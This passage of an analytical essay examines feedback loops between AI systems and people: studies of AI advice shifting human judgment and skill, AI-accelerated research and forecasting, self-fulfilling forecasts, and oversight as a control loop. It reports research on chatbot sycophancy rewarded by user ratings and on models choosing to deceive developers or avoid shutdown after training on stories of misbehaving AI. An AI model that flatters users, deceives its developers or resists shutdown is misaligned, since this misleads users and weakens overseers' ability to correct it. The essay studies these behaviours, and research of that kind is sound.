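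This reply is right that zero influence is neither achievable nor desirable. It leaves open which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the comparison with teachers has limits. How pleased pupils are with their new opinions does not usually determine what their teacher does the next year. Parents, colleagues and inspectors also judge the teaching, and the teacher has not spent the year shaping their views. A chatbot trained on its users' approval may have no comparable check, and it may influence millions of people in the same way at once.

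A person's approval after the change is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate, because successful manipulation also produces approval. It seems more useful to ask how the change happened. Diana's case looks much better if she hired the trainer, knows that it will nudge her when she is tired, and can switch it off. Bob's looks worse if the system hid what it was doing or misled him about the facts. None of this appears in the ratings, although developers could record much of it.

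Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to changes that every version of a person would accept, and lose much of its value, or they can make contestable judgments about which influence is good. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. People often ask for consent first. But as Paul's vampire example suggests, someone who consents to a deep change can't fully know what they are agreeing to, so it also matters whether they can reverse the change once they find out.

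## Evidence that AI advice changes the people who use it

People may not notice that AI advice has changed them, and they can't reverse a change they don't notice. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that, in experiments with 1,401 participants, people picked up an algorithm's bias without realising how strongly it had influenced them. The case against forecasts that assume decision-makers don't change depends on evidence like this, since one of its premises is that AI systems change the people who direct them. But hardly anyone has studied those people directly. Most of the participants so far have been paid volunteers who used a program once, online, and had no say in how it worked. Doctors who use AI in their daily work are more like the people who direct AI systems than these volunteers are.

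### Beliefs and judgment

Glickman and Sharot first showed each of 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and asked whether the faces in each group were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

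The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and when a pattern is hard to learn, a network can reduce its errors by giving the majority answer more often. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained one network on correct answers after changing 3% of them to "more sad", and its bias was also 3 points. They trained another on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time.

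Fifty new people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they judged a group of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. With it they averaged 56.3%, and they reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

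People who saw other people's answers, which had the same small bias as the original group's, learned no significant bias. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who worked with the network. Part of the difference came from how the network was labeled. When Glickman and Sharot presented it as another person, participants still learned its bias, but they reached only 55.3% in the last block.

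People can also become more accurate in this way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with several algorithms for 30 trials each. An accurate one cut the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. Another algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points, less than a tenth of its bias. Their average error did not increase. In follow-ups where 50 people worked with a single algorithm for longer, both effects were larger. The accurate and biased algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

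A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. The researchers also asked people to pick the probable financial manager from a set of six faces. After looking at the pictures, people chose a White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

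All of these effects appeared within the experiment, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long they last. The effects may fade, because people seem to correct this bias with practice. The first 50 participants, who had no AI, answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% after that.

### A rational user can learn the wrong lesson

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a perfectly rational user learns from a machine that seems better at a task than they are. The user is a doctor who sees a model's forecast of how long a patient will live. The doctor first treats the forecast as evidence about how well the treatment works, then uses the updated belief to choose a dose.

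The model has no information about the treatment a new patient will get, so its forecast reflects how doctors treated similar patients in the past. When it predicts that a patient has two months to live, a heavy dose may help if those past patients received very little treatment. If they received the heaviest dose available, the same dose will probably only add to the patient's suffering.

In the simulations, survival in months follows the rule

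survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

plus a little noise. The true effect is one month per unit of the drug. The doctor can give 10 units or 20, and gives 20 only if the larger dose seems likely to add more than five months.

For a patient with a weight of 80, the model forecasts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months, because similar patients received 12 units on average. A doctor who knows that average can work out the drug's true effect from the forecast, even after starting with a mistaken view of the drug. The larger dose adds ten months, so the doctor gives it.

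Another doctor starts with the right view of the drug's effect but believes that past patients received 30 units. To make sense of a forecast of 16 months, this doctor has to conclude that each unit adds only 0.4 months. The larger dose now seems to add four months, so the doctor gives the smaller one and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the forecast, the doctor would have given the larger dose.

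In simulations by Nyberg and colleagues, advice corrected doctors who were wrong only about the drug, but it could harm the patients of doctors who were wrong about which treatment earlier patients had received. Mistakes about patients' outcomes in general had to be very large before they changed a decision. Telling doctors which treatment the earlier patients had received would have prevented the harm. Improving the model or the doctors' reasoning would not have helped, because the forecasts were already sound and the doctors reasoned perfectly.

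Real doctors are not perfect Bayesians, and the simulations cover one forecast and one update on artificial data. The simulations show how advice could do harm, but we don't know how often it does in hospitals.

### Choosing when an AI has predicted the choice

A prediction can affect people who never learn what it was. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* using Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have used since the 1960s to separate causal from evidential reasoning. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted they will take both. The participant chooses after the AI has made its prediction, without knowing what it was.

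Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. But someone who expects the AI to be right may reason that they will earn $3 by taking only Box B and $1 by taking both.

| Experiment | Participants | Took only Box B with an AI predictor | Took only Box B in the comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | 200 | 41% | 26% (random wheel) |
| Real money, some after a chat with the AI | 601 | 45% without the chat, 42% after it | 15% (random generator) |
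| Imagined choices about jobs and phone plans | 303 | 27% | 11% (no predictor), 37% (human expert) |

In the two experiments with real money, about 43% of people facing the AI gave up the certain dollar, although the AI could not predict anyone's choice. Each of them lost a quarter of the $4 they could have had if Box B was full, or all of their possible earnings if it was empty. Averaged over all participants, the loss was between 11% and 43% of possible earnings.

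Evidential reasoning doesn't fully explain the result. If the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B is worth 3p on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p). The first is larger only when p is above two thirds, but participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. Those who took only Box B also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people treat a prediction as a fact about what they are going to do, and then act to match it. This fits the data, though they infer it partly from a computational model of the choices. The effect isn't unique to AI, since a human expert had a slightly stronger one.

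In a fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its predictions were right 48.5% of the time in the first round and 69.3% in the last. The program never changed, so accuracy rose because more people took both boxes, though the two figures alone could suggest that the AI had learned to read people. Naito and Shirado call the effect self-fulfilling, but ordinary learning could account for much of it, because people who took only Box B kept finding it empty. Ordinary learning less easily explains why 31% still took only Box B in the last round, twice the rate in the earlier experiment with a random generator.

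### When people see the prediction

People who are shown a prediction about themselves may also resist it. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to a stranger. Each of the 754 online participants had 200 points, worth £2. An AI tool trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each person's age, income and similar details to predict whether they would give at most 50 points, 51 to 100, or more. In tests, the tool had predicted the right range 62% of the time.

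People who saw a prediction were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, although the researchers had expected people to defy the tool to prove that they were free. But they gave 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% for people who saw no prediction, a drop of about an eighth. Checking whether the tool had picked the right range would not have detected this drop.

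Something other than seeing the prediction may have caused some or all of the effect. In another group, a human expert had tested the tool and decided whether participants would see its predictions. Participants who saw no prediction because the expert had rejected the tool gave about 29%, less than anyone else. The control group gave more, though it had also heard about the tool and seen no prediction, so the expert's decision itself may have led people to give less.

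Defiance seems to depend on the person and on how accurate the predictor appears. Participants with a stronger general tendency to resist pressure fell below the predicted range more often or by a larger margin when they saw a prediction. Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when they believed the test was fairly or very accurate. Nobody in these experiments could gain by matching a prediction, whereas Naito and Shirado's participants could hope to get $3.

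### Advice that makes disagreement costly

An AI system can change what someone does without changing how they see the case. In McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail until trial. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost c₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend has a cost c₂. Without any advice, the judge should release the defendant if

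risk of offending ≤ c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Now a program recommends jail. If the judge overrules it and the defendant offends, the judge faces an extra penalty Δ, which might be an audit, bad press or private regret. The rule becomes

risk of offending ≤ c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, a judge should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If Δ = 2, the limit falls to about 17%. A judge who still puts the risk at 20% after weighing the recommendation along with everything else will now jail the defendant. Even if the judge noticed something in court that the program could not know, that knowledge no longer affects the decision.

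McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the program should recommend jail less often, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. They did not test their theory with an experiment, but they cite Albright's research on real bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. This kind of change should be easy to reverse if it comes from an employer's penalty for overruling the program, because the employer can drop the penalty, but it would be harder to reverse if it comes from regret.

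### Skill when the AI is off

Changes in skill could last longer. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers, performed the 1,443 examinations. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence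 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed over those six months. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

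Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
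|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no other significant change in the table. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two found about the same number. The AI did not help the experienced doctors even while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to rely on it, and several found its sound signal disturbing.

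The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor might search less carefully while AI is part of the routine and recover afterwards. The studies' confidence intervals also overlap. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true value of 0.8 would fit both results, and it would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28% to about 24%, which would matter to patients.

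Other evidence is limited. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were best at detection improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may gain or lose skill over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

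If skills do fade, trials of AI may exaggerate its benefits, a possibility that Budzyń and colleagues raised. If doctors with AI found adenomas in 30% of examinations, the gain would be 1.6 points over the 28.4% that the Polish doctors managed before AI, but 7.6 points over the 22.4% they managed afterwards. In a trial that used the later figure as its baseline, 6 points of the measured gain would only make up for a loss that the AI may have caused.

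Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that learners can do better with AI while their later unaided work stays the same or gets worse. The effect depends heavily on how learners use AI. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites one such experiment in high-school mathematics, by Bastani and colleagues, which found that AI without guardrails can harm learning.

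One programmer may use AI to avoid practice and another to practise better, but the work they produce with it can look the same, so managers may find it hard to tell them apart. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data suggest that supervised contests that ban AI help to distinguish the two kinds of user, though such records cannot show directly how anyone used AI. Companies' own records have a similar gap, because they show people using existing skills much more readily than developing new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* therefore does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

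### Values and reliance

Flattery from chatbots may change how people treat each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found flattering replies in all the leading chatbots they examined. Such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel or to repair it. They also make people trust the chatbot more, prefer it and depend on it more. Training on users' ratings would therefore reward these replies.

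Researchers have looked for similar patterns in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) set out criteria for identifying conversations where an AI may weaken a person's own judgment. Some concern facts, as when a chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory or a user accepts its claims without question. Others concern values, as when a chatbot tells users what they ought to care about instead of helping them work it out. These are warning signs, but a conversation by itself can't show that the AI changed anyone, because a user who agrees with a conspiracy theory may have believed it beforehand.

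To measure how AI changes beliefs, researchers need to know what people believed before talking to it, and preferably what happened to similar people who didn't talk to it. AI can also change beliefs for the better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, cited by Naito and Shirado) reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This is the opposite of what happened to Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, and it suggests that at least some effects of AI on beliefs outlast the conversation.

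### How much of the loop researchers have seen

Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI's effect on people. Some of it shows that people change, while other results, such as those from Norway, show little or no lasting effect. People's effect on AI is less in doubt, because developers routinely train systems on human judgments. People may also behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them, as Naito and Shirado note, citing earlier work by Treiman, Ho and Kool.

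In one experiment by Glickman and Sharot, a first group's answers shaped a network, which then shaped a second group. But the second group's answers never went back into the network, and nobody was in both groups. The AI in Naito and Shirado's repeated game kept making the same prediction whatever people did, and the Norwegian doctors used the same version of their program throughout.

Williams and colleagues completed the feedback loop, but only with simulated users. The closest case with real people is Meta's correction of the chatbot that overused emojis. In that case, the developers' standards did not decline as they got used to the system, and the company had no comparison group.

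None of these studies follows the same people and the same AI system from a change in the people's judgment to a change in the system and back. Glickman and Sharot's task would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one new network on the answers of people who had worked with the biased network, and another on the answers of people who had worked alone. They could then have each group work with the network trained on its own answers, and see whether the two groups' judgments drifted further apart.

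## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

Nobody has published such an experiment, but AI companies run a rough version of it every day, without a comparison group. Their developers use AI to write code, suggest experiments and check results, and then use what they learn to build the next system.

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot some measure of ability against time and extend the line. This method ignores the feedback between AI systems and the people who direct them. It works if laboratories keep doing research in the same way, still want to move at the same speed, and train their models on the same sort of text, but AI can change all three.

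### AI that helps to build its successor

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings from its own models, so the exact level is doubtful, but only a very odd rating method would produce a rise that large by itself.

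A better AI does more research, which produces a better AI. This feedback is reflexive only if the AI also changes the developers' judgment, for instance about which experiment to run next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Researchers who see results like these have a reason to defer to Claude, though the test didn't measure how often they do.

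Whether the loop makes progress accelerate is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which yields better AI. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research effort, but each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than 7.

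Now suppose the AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power, so effort grows by a factor of only 1.3. The next doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or nearly 14 months. Progress slows even though AI is doing a growing share of the work. Davidson thinks that recent evidence rules out the strongest form of this bottleneck but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

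If AI's help keeps growing and no bottleneck cancels it, a forecast that ignores the feedback loop will underestimate the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, based on how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

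That is a large miss, but we can't attribute all of it to AI's help with research. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, and developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to separate the causes of faster progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration (results summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On that guess, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2.

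Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had already warned that the public evidence was too thin for forecasting automated AI research and came mostly from patchy voluntary releases.

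The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters who apply the coding trend to work that depends on judgment could therefore expect progress too soon.

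AI has changed the programmers whose work METR wanted to measure. METR had been comparing how fast they work with and without AI, but more and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that this probably makes the measured speed-up too low, because the people who refuse are likely to be the ones AI helps most.

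### Whether the trend already includes the loop

A defender of the simple forecast can argue that AI has helped AI researchers for years. If so, the past trend already includes that help, and raising the forecast to account for feedback would count it twice.

This objection holds as long as the loop keeps the same strength. A savings account that pays 5% a year is a feedback loop, since the interest earns interest, but last year's growth rate still predicts next year's exactly. The prediction fails if the bank raises the rate as the balance grows. Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months, which looks much more like a rising rate than a fixed one.

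This matters more the further ahead a forecast extends. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about 10-fold in one year and 100-fold in two. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 14-fold in the first year, close enough that a forecaster might not notice the difference. Over two years it grows nearly 1,400-fold. Frequent updating keeps short-term forecasts usable but does little for long-term ones, much as Lucas found with economic forecasts.

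The measured doubling time has been falling. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead cut their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the reduction came from a new version of METR's test and from reanalysing old data, so it is weak evidence that the loop was getting stronger. The loop could also weaken, for example if researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

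One alternative is to forecast the loop directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, take the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the result. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work 5 times as fast after 18 months. This method lets AI's contribution grow, but the forecaster still has to assume a doubling time. It also needs a good measurement of the speed-up, which METR found hard to get.

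### Forecasts that change what laboratories do

The people who control the pace of AI development read forecasts about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the speed of recent progress as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A forecast of the risk is therefore partly a forecast of their choices, and it may influence those choices.

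Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anyone who had assumed Anthropic would not delay would have predicted too early a date for its next model.

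The six-week delay seems to have a tiny effect on overall progress. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

It is also unclear whether forecasts caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted more time to improve security and alignment. The company might have wanted that regardless of the forecasts.

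Stronger responses may follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of accelerating progress and proposed that developers agree to common limits until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing down.

Warnings could also speed up AI development. A company or government that hears its rivals will soon have extremely powerful AI has a reason to hurry. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first". Nobody knows how large this effect is, so we can't be sure whether published forecasts make such AI arrive sooner or later.

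### The circularity problem

Central banks have a related difficulty with forecasts of inflation. Economists Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed it in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2% and relies on private forecasters to warn it of trouble. Let s be the inflation rate if the bank does nothing, F the published forecast, and k the strength of the bank's reaction:

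inflation = s − k(F − 2)

A forecast that allows for the bank's reaction comes true when

F = 2 + (s − 2) ÷ (1 + k)

If inflation is heading for 5%, the true forecast is 5% when the bank ignores forecasts (k = 0), 3% when k = 2, and 2.3% when k = 9. The more strongly the bank reacts, the closer the forecast is to 2%, and the harder it becomes to see that anything was wrong. In the extreme case, where everyone trusts the bank to hit its target, the forecast is 2% whatever s is, so it doesn't help the bank decide whether to raise interest rates.

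The same thing could happen with warnings about AI. Suppose that a dangerous project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, or 1% if the government stops it, and that the government stops any project with a forecast risk above 5%. If the forecast is 20%, the government stops the project and the risk falls to 1%. If the forecast is 1%, the government lets the project continue and the risk stays at 20%. No forecast comes true, because the actual risk jumps downwards when the forecast rises above 5%, in the same way as the contrarian's response.

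Governments are nowhere near this responsive, so forecasts of AI risk still carry plenty of information. They would carry less if governments began to act on them reliably.

### Forecasts that state the response they assume

A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 20% risk if nobody stops the project and a 1% risk if the government does. Both can be correct whatever the government decides, and they keep the information that the single number left out.

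Some AI forecasters already make their forecasts conditional on what people do. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", and then urges people to push for such interventions. If the interventions delay superintelligence, that delay will not make the forecast wrong.

Other forecasts estimate the effect of a particular policy. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland both estimated how much difference such waits would make:

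| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI can do all AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI can do all AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
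| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays can be longer than the wait because delaying one generation of AI also slows work on the next. They are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures are also useful only if laboratories would follow the policy.

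People who want a single date have to estimate how likely each response is. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar combined the AI Futures Project's dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks with a panel's forecasts of deliberate slowdowns. The project's dates assume no extra slowing. Allowing for slowdowns made the median date 7 to 9 months later, a much larger correction than anything Anthropic has announced so far would justify.

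The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late. Oscar doubts this, because governments have more time to pass laws if progress is slower. Panel members also disagreed widely about whether a slowdown that lasted a year would stretch to two, with estimates of the chance ranging from 17% to 80%.

Conditional forecasts can mislead in another way. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If nobody slows down, the chance of disaster is 30% in the hard case and 2% in the easy one. Governments see more alarming accidents in the hard case, so they slow down 80% of the time there and only 20% of the time in the easy one. When we learn that governments *have not* slowed down, the chance that we are in the hard case falls to 20%, and the risk is

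0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

But if someone *prevented* governments from slowing down in every case, the average risk would be 16%. A lobbyist against regulation who quoted 7.6% as the risk without it would understate that risk by more than half.

The mistake can also go the other way. If slowdowns remove the danger completely, someone might reason that governments slow down half the time, multiply the 16% by one half, and get a total risk of 8%. The right answer is half of 7.6%, or 3.8%. Oscar makes this point about estimates of the total risk from AI, which are too pessimistic if they ignore the link between danger and response. A forecaster therefore needs to say whether people will observe "no slowdown" or bring it about.

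### Writing about AI as training data

Even a carefully conditional forecast can also change AI by becoming training data. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including predictions about how AI will behave. A model trained on thousands of stories about scheming AI might act more like the AI in them. If so, a forecaster who ignores this effect would underestimate bad behaviour as gloomy writing accumulates, and overestimate it if hopeful writing becomes dominant.

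Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

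The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in some situation. Each question offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

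| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that writing about AI can affect a model's answers, and the effect of the good examples carried over to situations the added documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding them raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook ones.

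Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this, then prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

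These models were far smaller than leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two answers rather than acting over many steps. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this stage, so some of the differences could be chance. They also wrote about 2,800 documents for each article question, many more than a typical forecast generates. One gloomy forecast would probably have no measurable effect, but decades of fiction and commentary might.

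The results give forecasters little reason to withhold warnings. Removing nearly all writing about AI lowered the misaligned rate on the article questions by 14 points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so they described the danger too. The added documents lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, so developers could respond to a worrying forecast without starting again.

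## What this means for human oversight

People who oversee an AI system have to respond to it themselves, and the system may have changed how they respond. They therefore can't deal with this feedback as a forecaster can, by publishing a forecast along with the human response it assumes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. A hospital whose doctors can no longer tell a good scan reading from a bad one has lost control of its diagnoses, even if its diagnostic program has no aims of its own.

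### Oversight as a control loop

Oversight starts with a goal. The overseer finds out what is happening (sensing), chooses what to do about it (decision) and does it (intervention), then starts again by checking what has changed. For example, a manager who approves an AI system's purchases wants good equipment at a fair price. They read the system's proposals, decide which to accept, and reject the rest or ask the developers to retrain it.

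Chin and colleagues add two requirements. First, the overseer must have enough capacity for whatever comes up, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A reviewer with time for 50 careful checks a day can examine only 5% of 1,000 answers, however good their judgement is. Second, the people and programs in the loop must have compatible goals. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may reject too few answers.

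The overseer's actions also have to track what the system is doing. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby proved a theorem that people usually quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that tries to keep an outcome steady. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it makes Z vary as little as possible (in technical terms, if it minimises the entropy of Z). They showed that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule

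R = h(S)

so that it always takes the same action in the same state.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes less varied by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them is needlessly complex.

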